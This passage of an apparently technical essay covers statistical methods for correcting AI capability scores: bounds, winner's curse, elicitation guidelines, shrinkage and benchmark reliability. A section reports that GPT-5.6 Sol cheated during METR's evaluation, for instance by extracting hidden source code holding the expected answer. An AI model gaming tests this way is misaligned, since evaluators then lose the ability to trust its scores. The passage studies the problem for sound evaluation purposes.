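The limit on interactions also fails. With faulted runs excluded, the other four models gained between 2 and 22 points. If an evaluator uses that 20-point spread as the limit, Opus should score between 58% and 78%. A limit based on a few models will tend to be too tight, because the next model may be more unusual than any of them.

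Few researchers seem to have applied partial identification to AI evaluation, and those who have were not studying elicitation. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) ask what share of texts belongs to a category, such as toxic, when language models have labelled the texts but nobody knows the true labels. The models may make the same mistakes because they share training data, so agreement between them proves little. Chen and colleagues show that the labels alone are consistent with any true share from 0% to 100%, even if toxic texts attract at least as many "toxic" votes as harmless ones.

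What narrows the range is outside evidence about accuracy. Suppose the models flag a share w of the texts, catch at least a share a of the toxic ones and clear at least a share b of the harmless ones. The true share θ then satisfies

(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a,

with any limit below 0 or above 1 replaced by 0 or 1. The same formula could apply to a benchmark on which a language model marks the answers. If the marker accepts 40% of answers, and human checks show that it accepts at least 90% of correct answers and rejects at least 80% of wrong ones, the true score is between 25% and 44%. Outside measurements matter just as much for Model X, because the shared-ranking assumption would narrow nothing if nobody had run W and Y under both scaffolds.

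Researchers in related fields use such bounds to evaluate options that nobody has tried. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) estimates the effect of assigning reviewers differently by replacing unseen outcomes, such as reviewers' confidence, with the lowest and then the highest possible value. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) narrows similar bounds by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes. An evaluator could likewise assume that similar inference budgets give similar results.

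### Estimating an upper limit from the search

None of this gives an upper limit for prompts that nobody has thought of. Spangher, Ho and colleagues try to estimate one in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) using capture–recapture, a method for counting animals. If biologists keep catching the same marked fish, they have probably seen most of the fish in the lake. The paper applies this reasoning to short pieces of prompt text that reliably improve a model's performance on a task.

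If a search has found S different pieces, f₁ of them once and f₂ of them twice, the estimated total is

S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)).

If a search has found 40 useful pieces, ten of them once and four of them twice, the estimated total is 49, so about nine remain to be found. Spangher and colleagues then fit a curve to the value of the pieces found so far and extend it to cover the missing ones. They could predict a search's later improvement partway through with an error of about 5%.

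The result is a forecast rather than a bound in Manski's sense. The formula tends to underestimate how many pieces are missing, and the fitted curve has to level off even if the real one would not. Spangher and colleagues also leave out changes that don't break down into pieces, such as a different tone. They state that the estimate covers only what their own search process has not yet found, and an actor with a different process might do better.

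### Why the best observed score is not a safe lower bound

The best of several noisy scores is usually too high, so it is a mistake to report the best observed score as a lower bound on the reachable score, although the best true score is one. Suppose five scaffolds all have a true score of 50%, and each runs on its own random sample of 50 tasks. Each observed score has a standard error of 7.1 points. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard errors above the mean, so the best observed score averages about 58%, eight points above what the actor can reach with these scaffolds. It exceeds 50% about 95% of the time.

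Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The excess is smaller when all the scaffolds attempt the same tasks, because an unusually easy sample then raises all five scores together and doesn't favour any one scaffold. Hu and Tang (2026) formalise this in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* by splitting the error into a part that all candidates share and a part specific to each one, and only the specific part inflates the winner's lead.

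The bias from reporting the best of five scaffolds' scores depends on the tasks. Suppose every scaffold solves half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so each has an expected score of 50%. The part of the standard error specific to each scaffold is then 4.2 points, and the best score averages about 55%. If every task were either certain or impossible, all five scaffolds would get the same score and choosing the best would add no bias, although that score could still be wrong.

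In Hu and Tang's experiments, a language model rewrote its own instructions over many rounds and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. When the set had 16 questions, the final score on it was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was one to five points. Part of the gap came from reusing the same questions. With 16 questions, the measured gain from rewrites accepted in the first round was too high by 9.1 points on average, and the accumulated gap after 11 to 20 rounds was 13.6 points.

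A selected prompt can be worse than the one it replaced. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the optimiser MIPROv2 returned prompts that were 1.6 points worse than the original, although its own scores on 16 questions implied a five-point gain.

The bias is smaller in ordinary benchmark tuning. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions. On the questions used to select it, the best prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on subject and tuning method. That score correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in only 109 of 176 comparisons.

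Xu and colleagues' own method, SIREN, repeatedly splits the questions in two, using one part to weight the candidate prompts and the other to score them. It gave the right answer in 167 comparisons. However, the reference value is based on SIREN's weighted mixture of prompts, which favours SIREN. They acknowledge that part of the measured bias comes from this difference in what the methods report.

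The size of the winner's curse also depends on what the evaluator compares the winning score with. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes comparisons with the truly best option, with a control, and with the selected option's own true value. For a lower bound on the reachable score, the relevant comparison is with the truly best of the tested arrangements. A company that installs the winning scaffold cares about that scaffold's true score, which may be lower than the best arrangement's.

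A safe lower bound has to allow for both selection and sampling error. The simplest method is to choose the scaffold on one set of tasks, score it on new ones and report the lower end of a confidence interval. Hu and Tang found that scoring the original and final prompts on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain. The typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still large.

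An evaluator who has no tasks to spare can use a stricter limit instead. If the best of five scaffolds solves 29 of 50 tasks, or 58%, the usual one-sided 95% lower limit is about 46%. Giving each scaffold a 99% limit leaves at most a 5% chance that any of the five limits is too high, and lowers the best scaffold's limit to about 42%. This works even if the scaffolds share tasks, but it is often stricter than necessary. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) presents a method that also allows any dependence between candidates and adapts to the amount of selection bias. Another remedy is to shrink the scores towards their average.

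### Reviewing failed runs

Selection makes a score too high, whereas faults in the scaffold make it too low, so METR's elicitation guidelines have evaluators sort failed runs into spurious failures and real limitations. A behavioural failure counts as spurious if an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, and if it keeps recurring in the same direction. For example, a model's failure is spurious if it habitually gives up with most of its tokens left, but reflects a real limitation if it sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will need.

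The guidelines also cover trade-offs, where an easy fix for one task may hurt performance on others. For example, an agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to check less would help on that task but could lead to mistakes on others.

Evaluators first work through the failures on a set of development tasks, fixing all the spurious ones, until they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. They then run the test set, where they must correct any remaining spurious failures but may not correct real ones. A third party can check the work by reading the transcripts, because every run that still counts as a failure needs an explanation that fits the rules.

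Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks, and reviewers attribute 14 of the 70 failures to the scaffold. The score depends on how the evaluator treats those 14 runs.

| Treatment of the 14 runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| They remain failures | 30/100 | 30% |
| The evaluator excludes them | 30/86 | 34.9% |
| They count as successes | 44/100 | 44% |

If the reviewers are right about the 14 runs, nobody knows whether the model would have solved those tasks with a working scaffold. The first and last rows are then Manski's bounds, and the range is 14 points wide because 14% of the outcomes are missing. Excluding the runs gives a single figure, 34.9%, but assumes that the model would have solved the 14 tasks as often as the other 86. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* warns that such an assumption may greatly reduce credibility. If a tool crashes mainly on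 long tasks, and long tasks are harder, 34.9% is too high.

The evaluator can avoid the choice by fixing the fault and rerunning the task or, as METR's rules also allow, continuing from where it went wrong. Fourteen reruns would usually take few resources compared with the original test, and would replace the range with a measurement. Trade-offs leave more room for judgement. If five of the 14 failures are trade-offs that the evaluator tried to fix during development, METR allows the evaluator to count them as failures. Counting only the other nine as successes then gives 39%.

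The guidelines deliberately make it harder to lower a score than to raise it. Evaluators have discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat, but they may not use it to lower the total score, because a developer could benefit from making a dangerous model look harmless. Successes can also be spurious, for instance when a bug makes the scoring code accept a wrong answer. METR recommends changing and rerunning such a task only if the code has a clear bug, or if a repeated human attempt shows that the task is much easier than first measured. When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet used them in a full evaluation or tested whether the categories of failure behave as it expected.

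### Tipping points

A tipping-point analysis starts from the decision and works back to the assumptions that would change it. Medical statisticians use it when patients drop out of a trial. They calculate how badly the missing patients would have had to fare for the drug's apparent benefit to disappear.

Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model can reach 50% on a benchmark, and the observed score is 30%. Better elicitation would have to add 0.85 in log-odds to reach the threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 1.21 when it moved from the simple scaffold (33%) to the best public one (62.2%), so an improvement about 70% as large would be enough.

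The other three correction formulas give figures between 66% and 75%, because the model's score is close to the one Claude 3.5 Sonnet started from. So the developer doesn't need to choose a formula, only to judge whether better elicitation could plausibly achieve about 70% of that earlier gain for this model.

Some measured gains are larger than 0.85 and some are much smaller. In Starace's Level 2 results, with faulted runs excluded, moving from ReAct to planner-actor-rater added 1.40 for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only about 0.11 for GPT-5.5. METR's 2024 work on GPT-4's scaffold added 0.36. The developer should treat a gain of 0.85 as a real possibility if the original scaffold had a serious fault, but a gain that large looks unlikely from switching between two well-tested coding scaffolds.

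The tipping point is uncertain. If the 30% comes from 100 tasks, its 95% interval runs from about 21% to 39%. A model whose true score is 39% needs another 0.45 in log-odds, while one at 21% needs 1.32, which is more than the whole gain of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other improvements can reduce the gain needed from the scaffold. If a larger inference budget adds 0.25 and the two effects add up, the scaffold needs to add only 0.60, or half of the earlier gain.

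The evaluator can also count the failures caused by the scaffold. The model scored 50% on 100 tasks, so it needs 20 more successes to reach the threshold, but the reviewers attributed only 14 of its failures to the scaffold. Even if it had succeeded on all 14, it would still be six tasks short, although a scaffold that helps with the model's real limitations might put it over the threshold. The tipping point doesn't give the probability of a 20-task gain.

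### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The treatment of disputed runs matters even more when the model cheated. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which it tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run under its ReAct scaffold. It defines cheating as any attempt to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

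METR calculated the horizon under three scoring rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

These are the same three options as for the 14 disputed runs, but here the highest result is more than 20 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven full-time working weeks. The second interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a horizon of this length.

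METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable for measuring what the model did within the rules, but it may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task without one. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing result by any means. That may be useful for studying how well a model can exploit a computer system, but extracting the answer to a programming task is poor evidence that the model could have written the program.

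The first interval, from five to 40 hours, contains neither of the other two estimates. A confidence interval is calculated for a fixed scoring rule and covers only the variation under that rule. If an evaluator published only the 11.3-hour estimate and its interval, readers would not learn that another rule gives 270 hours.

METR published all three figures but said none was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. METR also noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different scaffold might have changed the number of disputed runs.

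### Multiverse analysis

METR varied one choice, whereas a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, reruns a study under every defensible combination of its debatable choices. The method suits AI evaluation because choices that look minor can change the conclusion. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) compared two common prompt styles and found that scores differed by more than 20% in some cases. The style that produced higher scores varied by model, so the choice of prompt also affected which model ranked higher.

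*PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports a small analysis of this kind for language models that judge text quality. It ran each judge under three prompts and recorded how often the same judge came first under all three. The overall averages hid most of the variation between prompts. Averaged over judges and languages, the choice of prompt changed the accuracy measure by at most 2.5 points on any criterion, but for a single judge in a single language, the best and worst prompts differed by 5.5 to 9.6 points on average. In 36 of the 84 judge-language pairs, each of the three prompts was best for some criterion.

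An evaluator can run a small multiverse analysis on the model that solved 30 of 100 tasks by combining three ways of treating the 14 disputed runs with three assumptions about a better scaffold design. The better design could add nothing, half of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain in log-odds, or all of it. The combinations are defensible only if the assumed gain excludes repairs to the faults behind the 14 runs, since the evaluator would otherwise count the same improvement twice.

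| Treatment of the 14 runs | No further gain | Half the gain | The full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 30.0% | 43.9% | 58.9% |
| Excluded | 34.9% | 49.5% | 64.2% |
| Successes | 44.0% | 58.9% | 72.4% |

Four of the nine results are above the 50% threshold, but that share depends on which scenarios the evaluator includes, so it is not the probability that the model reaches the threshold. If the evaluator adds a column for three-quarters of the gain, all three new results are above 50%, and the share rises from 44% to seven out of 12, even though the evaluator has run no new tasks. The nine results also reuse the same 100 tasks, so they are not independent. If those tasks happen to be unusually easy, every figure in the table is too high.

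To get a probability, the evaluator has to say how likely each assumption is. Suppose the three treatments of the disputed runs are equally likely, and the evaluator gives a 60% chance to no further gain, 30% to half the gain and 10% to the full gain, independently of the treatment. The chance of reaching 50% is then 10% plus one-third of 30%, or 20%. Someone who thinks the full gain is more likely will get a higher figure from the same table.

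## Regularisation, pooling and the design of further tests

A prior is the set of probabilities an evaluator assigns to the possible sizes of an effect before looking at new measurements. Assigning 60%, 30% and 10% to three possible scaffold gains is a crude prior. If the evaluator then runs the model a few times under the new scaffold, partial pooling can combine the prior with the results. Combining them matters most when there are few runs, because an effect measured on a handful of tasks can be far too high or too low.

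### How partial pooling works

Suppose a small test suggests that a new scaffold adds 1.2 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.6. Taking the 1.2 at face value ignores everything the evaluator knows about other scaffolds, while using the average effect of other scaffolds ignores the test. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two:

corrected effect = m + w(y − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

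Here y is the measured effect, s is its standard error, m is the centre of the prior, and τ is the prior's standard deviation, or how much true effects vary around m. The larger the standard error, the more the formula pulls the measured effect towards m. This pull, called shrinkage, is a form of regularisation. The formula is exact if the true effects and the measurement errors both follow normal distributions.

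With a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, the weight w is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.36), or 0.41, and the corrected effect is 0.49. The table applies this and three alternatives to a model with an observed score of 30%.

| Prior | Weight on the measured effect | Corrected effect | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | 1.00 | 1.20 | 59% |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 51% |
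| Centred on 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 41% |
| Centred on 0.8, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 53% |

The last prior would suit an evaluator who knows that similar scaffolds usually add about 0.8. It gives the measurement the same small weight as the prior above it, but its corrected score is 12 points higher because its centre is different.

The prior matters less with more runs. Four times as many runs would halve the standard error to 0.3. If the measured effect stayed at 1.2, the two priors centred on zero would give 51% and 56%, instead of 41% and 51%.

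An evaluator who has measured many scaffold effects can use them to estimate τ, the standard deviation of the true effects. Measured effects vary more than true effects because each includes some error, so their variance is roughly τ² + s², where s is the standard error of each measurement. If the measured effects have a variance of 0.61 and each has a standard error of 0.6, subtracting 0.6² = 0.36 leaves 0.25, which gives an estimated τ of 0.5. With only two or three scaffolds, this estimate is very unreliable.

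### When shrinkage understates capability

Shrinkage improves accuracy on average if the prior is sound. If true effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, shrinking the measured effects reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error from 0.60 to 0.38. The expected error falls for scaffolds whose true effect is between about −0.93 and 0.93, but rises for the other 6% or so. For a scaffold with a true effect of 1.2, the shrunken estimate would average only 0.49, and the typical error would rise from 0.60 to 0.75.

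Unusually helpful scaffolds matter most in a safety assessment. Zero is also a doubtful centre for the effect of a scaffold built to improve performance. If such scaffolds add 0.8 on average, a model that starts at 30% would typically reach 49%. Shrinking towards zero with a τ of 0.5 would instead give an average correction of 0.33 and an estimated score of 37%.

Shrinking the estimated gain from elicitation towards zero is cautious for some decisions but not others. It protects a buyer from paying for a scaffold that looked good by luck, and it counteracts the selection bias from reporting the best of several noisy scores. But for someone deciding whether a model is dangerous, it increases the chance of underestimating the model's capability, which is the more serious mistake.

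A single corrected score can also hide how much the result depends on the prior. A model at 30% needs a gain of 0.85 in log-odds to reach 50%. If the measured effect is 1.2, the chance that the true effect is at least 0.85 is 18% with the narrower zero-centred prior and 53% with the wider one. An evaluator should report both figures unless there is evidence for one of the priors.

### How much models and scaffolds vary

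Leaderboards provide some of that evidence. Hardy and colleagues analysed 22 benchmarks, nine from HAL and 13 from the Harbor Index, a set of difficult tasks taken from many benchmarks. Their method splits the variation in results into parts. For each HAL benchmark, they fitted

log-odds of success = constant + task + model + scaffold + task-model + task-scaffold + model-scaffold.

The terms with two names are interactions. The task-model term, for example, captures how much better or worse a model does on a particular task than its general ability and the task's difficulty would predict. Each term has a variance V, which measures how much it differs from case to case. With nₜ tasks and nₛ scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking is

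Vₘ / (Vₘ + Vₜₘ/nₜ + Vₘₛ/nₛ + Vₑ/(nₜnₛ)).

The subscripts m, s and t stand for model, scaffold and task, and Vₑ is the leftover variation, fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29, in this kind of fit. A scaffold that helps every model equally does not change the ranking, so Vₛ does not appear. For a ranking of complete systems, differences between scaffolds are part of what the evaluator wants to measure:

(Vₘ + Vₛ + Vₘₛ) / (Vₘ + Vₛ + Vₘₛ + (Vₜₘ + Vₜₛ + Vₑ)/nₜ).

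The formula for inter-scaffold reliability is

(Vₘ + Vₜₘ/nₜ) / (Vₘ + Vₜₘ/nₜ + Vₘₛ + Vₑ/nₜ).

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and two scaffolds. Let the model, scaffold and model-scaffold variances each be 0.5, and the variances of the two task interactions each be 1. The reliability is then 0.97 for the system ranking and 0.64 for the model ranking, and the inter-scaffold reliability is 0.49. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only to 0.67, because the model-scaffold variance divided by the number of scaffolds, Vₘₛ/nₛ, stays at 0.25.

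HAL's real results show the same pattern, with system rankings far more reliable than model rankings. Unlimited tasks would help most on tau-bench Airline, raising the reliability of the model ranking from 0.572 to 0.669. The estimates are uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. Inter-scaffold reliability is lowest on Online-Mind2Web, at 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577). It is highest on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, at 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947).

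A scaffold can shift every score without changing the ranking, so Hardy and colleagues define a separate reliability coefficient that also counts differences in task difficulty and scaffold strength as error. This coefficient was lower than ranking reliability on all nine benchmarks and close to zero on several. Comparing a corrected score with a fixed threshold requires this second kind of reliability.

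### What HAL implies for a correction

Hardy and colleagues also fitted all nine HAL benchmarks together, which lets results on one benchmark inform estimates on another. The table gives the typical size, in log-odds, of several sources of variation.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of tasks within a benchmark | 2.41 | 2.25 to 2.58 |
| Scaffolds | 0.79 | 0.06 to 1.74 |
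| Models | 0.78 | 0.52 to 1.07 |
| Benchmark-scaffold interaction | 0.69 | 0.06 to 1.43 |
| Model-scaffold interaction, the same on every benchmark | 0.36 | 0.05 to 0.61 |
| Model-scaffold interaction, specific to one benchmark | 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.79 |

Scaffolds and models appear to matter about equally, but the estimate for scaffolds is much less certain. Its interval includes both 0.5 and 1.0, so the data do not determine how wide a prior for scaffold effects should be.

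The last two rows give a rough idea of how well a correction can carry over from other models. When a model switches scaffolds, it loses one pair of interactions and gains another, so the variance of the change is 2 × (0.36² + 0.55²), or 0.86, and the standard deviation is 0.93. Suppose the average gain from the switch is exactly 1.2, and a model currently solves a task 30% of the time. Its predicted success rate after the switch is 59% with the average gain, but 36% or 78% if the gain is one standard deviation lower or higher.

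That range comes from how models differ, so a small test of the model itself would narrow it, while even unlimited data on other models would not. If the test has a standard error of 0.6, partial pooling reduces the uncertainty from 0.93 to 0.50. This fits the earlier finding by Ge and colleagues that about ten tasks were enough to match the accuracy of a prediction based on a model's other scaffolds.

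### Why a prior can't replace a missing comparison

Eleven of HAL's 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the results cannot show whether each of these scaffolds is good in general or merely suits its benchmark. If such a scaffold raises the log-odds of success by 0.8, the pooled fit divides the 0.8 in proportion to two variances, 0.79² for scaffolds in general and 0.69² for the benchmark-scaffold interaction. It attributes about 0.45 to the scaffold's general strength and 0.35 to its match with the benchmark.

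An evaluator using this fit to predict the scaffold's effect on other benchmarks would start from 0.45. Nobody has observed the scaffold on another benchmark, so the split between its general and benchmark-specific effects comes entirely from the fit's assumptions about scaffolds as a group. Even with unlimited tasks on the original benchmark, the general effect would still have a standard deviation of about 0.52.

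HAL's results are all connected, because nine models appear on every benchmark and one general-purpose scaffold appears on eight of the nine benchmarks. The ninth, Online-Mind2Web, shares one scaffold with AssistantBench and none with the other seven.

When Hardy and colleagues removed AssistantBench, that link disappeared. The software still produced estimates, and the overall variances hardly changed, which is possible because they describe the collection as a whole. But without AssistantBench, the data could not separate the strength of Online-Mind2Web's scaffolds from the difficulty of its tasks. Comparing an estimate's uncertainty before and after adding the data is one way to spot this problem. If the uncertainty is the same, the data added nothing, and the estimate is just the prior.

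Priors also affect the reliability figures. Hardy and colleagues used their software's default prior for every standard deviation in the fit. Its median is about 1.9 in log-odds, and a shift of that size would take a success rate from 50% to 87%. Such a wide prior can strongly influence the results when a benchmark has only two scaffolds. An ordinary logistic fit without priors estimated the model variance at essentially zero on both USACO, the competitive-programming benchmark, and AssistantBench, which would make the reliability of their model rankings zero too. The Bayesian fit gives median reliabilities of 0.375 and 0.182 respectively. Hardy and colleagues reasonably distrust the zeros, because fits without priors often estimate a variance of zero when data are sparse and uneven. But the data evidently don't determine these two reliabilities well, and the estimates depend heavily on the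 choice of method.

The results also depend on the numerical scale used in the analysis. A linear fit treats a pass as 1 and a failure as 0 on an ordinary numerical scale, and handles very low scores badly. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark where every model scored below 10%, the linear fit attributed 58% of the variation to leftover noise, compared with 15% for the logistic fit without priors. Hardy and colleagues advise comparing several methods and treating disagreement between them as a sign that the benchmark has too little data to answer the question.

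### Choosing which runs to add

The reliability formulas show where extra runs would help. In the invented benchmark with 100 tasks and two scaffolds, each model needs 200 runs, and the model ranking has a reliability of 0.64. Running 50 tasks under four scaffolds also takes 200 runs per model but raises the reliability to 0.76. Running 200 tasks under two scaffolds takes 400 runs per model and raises it only to about 0.65.

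Spreading tasks over more benchmarks can help in the same way. Hardy and colleagues project that dividing a fixed number of tasks among the nine HAL benchmarks, rather than drawing them all from one, would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full HAL set costs more than $47,000 to run, but they estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71. In a separate check, they repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, and the resulting rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with HAL's full ranking, which may itself be wrong.

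They also compared their pooled model estimates with four agent benchmarks outside HAL. The estimates ordered roughly 89% of model pairs the same way as the outside benchmarks, compared with 73% for simple averages of HAL scores. This is encouraging for pooling, but three of the four comparisons had only six or seven models, and none of the four differences was statistically significant on its own.

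Removing CORE-Bench Hard reduced the estimated reliability more than removing any other benchmark, mainly because one of its scaffolds separated strong models from weak ones unusually well. An evaluator with money for one more benchmark should prefer one that separates strong models from weak ones and shares scaffolds with the existing benchmarks.

Only one model ran on USACO under both of HAL's scaffolds, so the most useful extra runs for estimating the average difference between the scaffolds would test more models under both. Someone correcting a particular model's score would learn more by running that model under the scaffold it hasn't used. Repeating some runs unchanged would also help, because HAL rarely ran the same combination of task, model and scaffold twice, and its data can't separate run-to-run variation from effects specific to a combination.

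### Averaging over rewordings

Prompts raise the same problem as scaffolds, but are much easier to vary. A benchmark usually uses only one wording for each question. If a model answers correctly, the wording may have helped, and we cannot measure how much it helped by adding more questions with one wording each.

Jo and Wilson make this explicit by writing the score on question i as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ,

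where θᵢ is the model's underlying performance on the question, s(xᵢ) is the effect of wording xᵢ and εᵢ is random error. The data reveal only the sum. A score of 0.7 could mean a performance of 0.7 with neutral wording or 0.5 with helpful wording. Jo and Wilson resolve this by assuming that the effects of natural wordings average to zero. Underlying performance is then the average over rewordings, and an evaluator can estimate it by testing several.

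The first method averages the scores within each question and then across questions. To calculate a confidence interval, it repeatedly draws whole questions at random, together with all their rewordings, because answers to rewordings of the same question are not independent. Suppose a model scores 40% on 100 questions with 20 rewordings each, and wording never changes whether it is right. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of 1.1 points, but the correct figure is 4.9, the same as for 100 answers.

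The second method estimates ability with an item response model, in which the chance of success on question i is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θ − bᵢ))) + s(xᵢ).

This adds two terms to the Rasch model, with its ability θ and difficulty bᵢ. One is the wording effect, and the other is the question's discrimination aᵢ, which describes how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The evaluator estimates aᵢ and bᵢ in advance from other models' results. The test then proceeds in steps:

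1. It starts from a prior guess of the model's ability.
2. It picks the unused question that should reveal most about that ability, which favours high discrimination and a success rate near 50%.
3. It asks several rewordings of the question and averages the scores.
4. It updates the ability estimate and repeats until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out.

On seven open models, this adaptive test needed only 4% to 27% of the questions to reach about the same precision as the first method. The two methods mostly ranked the models in the same order, but the adaptive test sometimes showed larger gaps between them, for example when a model did well on harder questions. This reduction in questions depends on having accurate difficulty and discrimination values. The first method measures accuracy, whereas the adaptive test measures ability relative to the prior.

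For the smaller models, accuracy typically varied by 10 to 50 percentage points between rewordings of a single question. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, it varied by 0 to 30 points. Much of this variation averages out over a benchmark. For the two OpenAI models, the benchmark score on the original wording differed from the average over rewordings by at most eight points.

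Averaging over wordings is a good way to estimate how a model will do for ordinary users who phrase their questions in many ways, but not what a skilled actor could achieve, because that actor would look for the best prompt. The average also depends on who writes the rewordings. Jo and Wilson used GPT-4.1 mini to reword a set of science questions, and it may phrase them differently from human users. The assumption that wording effects average to zero can't be tested with the same rewordings, because the method defines underlying performance as their average.

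### METR's slope penalty

A regularisation setting also affected one of the best-known measures of AI capability. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains how an unintended penalty distorted its estimates of time horizons. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit should choose the h and β that make the observed results most likely. Until 3 March 2026, it also subtracted a penalty of β², which made every curve too flat.

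A flatter curve raises the estimated 50% horizon of a strong model because most of the tasks are shorter than that horizon. If a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, a curve with a slope of 0.60 falls to 50% at about 10 hours, while one with a slope of 0.55 falls to 50% at about 12.4 hours. For weak models, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so a flatter curve tends to lower the estimate.

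METR fixed the mistake by making the penalty too weak to matter. That change alone reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with smaller effects on earlier models. It generally raised 80% horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed four times in five, because the flat curves had made them too short. The post also includes sensitivity checks of other changes to the analysis, which were not part of the March correction.

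One of those checks shows that the problem was pulling the slopes towards zero, not regularisation itself. Zero is an odd default, since it would mean that a model does equally well on one-minute and ten-hour tasks. METR tried pulling each slope towards the average slope across all models instead. It then left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted each model's results on it. Stronger pulls gave better predictions, and a single slope shared by all models predicted best of all the methods tested. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently added more noise than information.

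The table gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model on this measure at the time, under several versions of the analysis.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected model, without the penalty | 12 hours |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes count as successes | 9 hours |
| One slope for all models | About 8 hours |
| Adjustment for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
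| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |

The second row is strange because the model's horizon falls even though the model is given extra successes. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and removing them makes it steeper. Extra successes don't make a model less capable, so the result points to a weakness in the shape of the curve.

The adjustment in the fourth row is itself an extrapolation. METR added random errors to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extended that relationship backwards to estimate the horizon with no errors. METR considers the result very uncertain. The private-task figure depends heavily on five public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks.

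Most reasonable alternative analyses gave estimates within METR's wide confidence intervals, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. The suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the long end of a strong model's curve. Leaving out task families can show which slope predicts best within the suite, but not whether that slope holds for longer tasks.

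An earlier expansion of the suite suggests that long tasks are worth adding. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Timing people on more of the existing long tasks would also improve the measurement.

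## Testing a correction against known or later-revealed capability

A corrected score estimates the result of a test that nobody ran, so the evaluator has no actual result to compare it with. A good fit to the existing scores is weak evidence about the missing one. To test a correction properly, evaluators need a case where the right answer is known. They can hide a score they have already measured, build a model with a capability they know about, or deliberately create a gap between models and see whether the correction removes it.

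### Hiding a measured score

An evaluator can test a correction on Starace's GAIA results by treating one model's planner-then-executor score as missing. The evaluator estimates it by adding the other four models' average gain over ReAct to the model's own ReAct score. The table gives this estimate for each model, using Level 2 scores and counting faulted runs as failures.

| Model | ReAct score | Predicted score | Measured score | Error in points |
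|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 41.3% | 22% | +19.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 58.0% | 60% | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 61.5% | 66% | −4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 72.8% | 86% | −13.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 82.5% | 82% | +0.5 |

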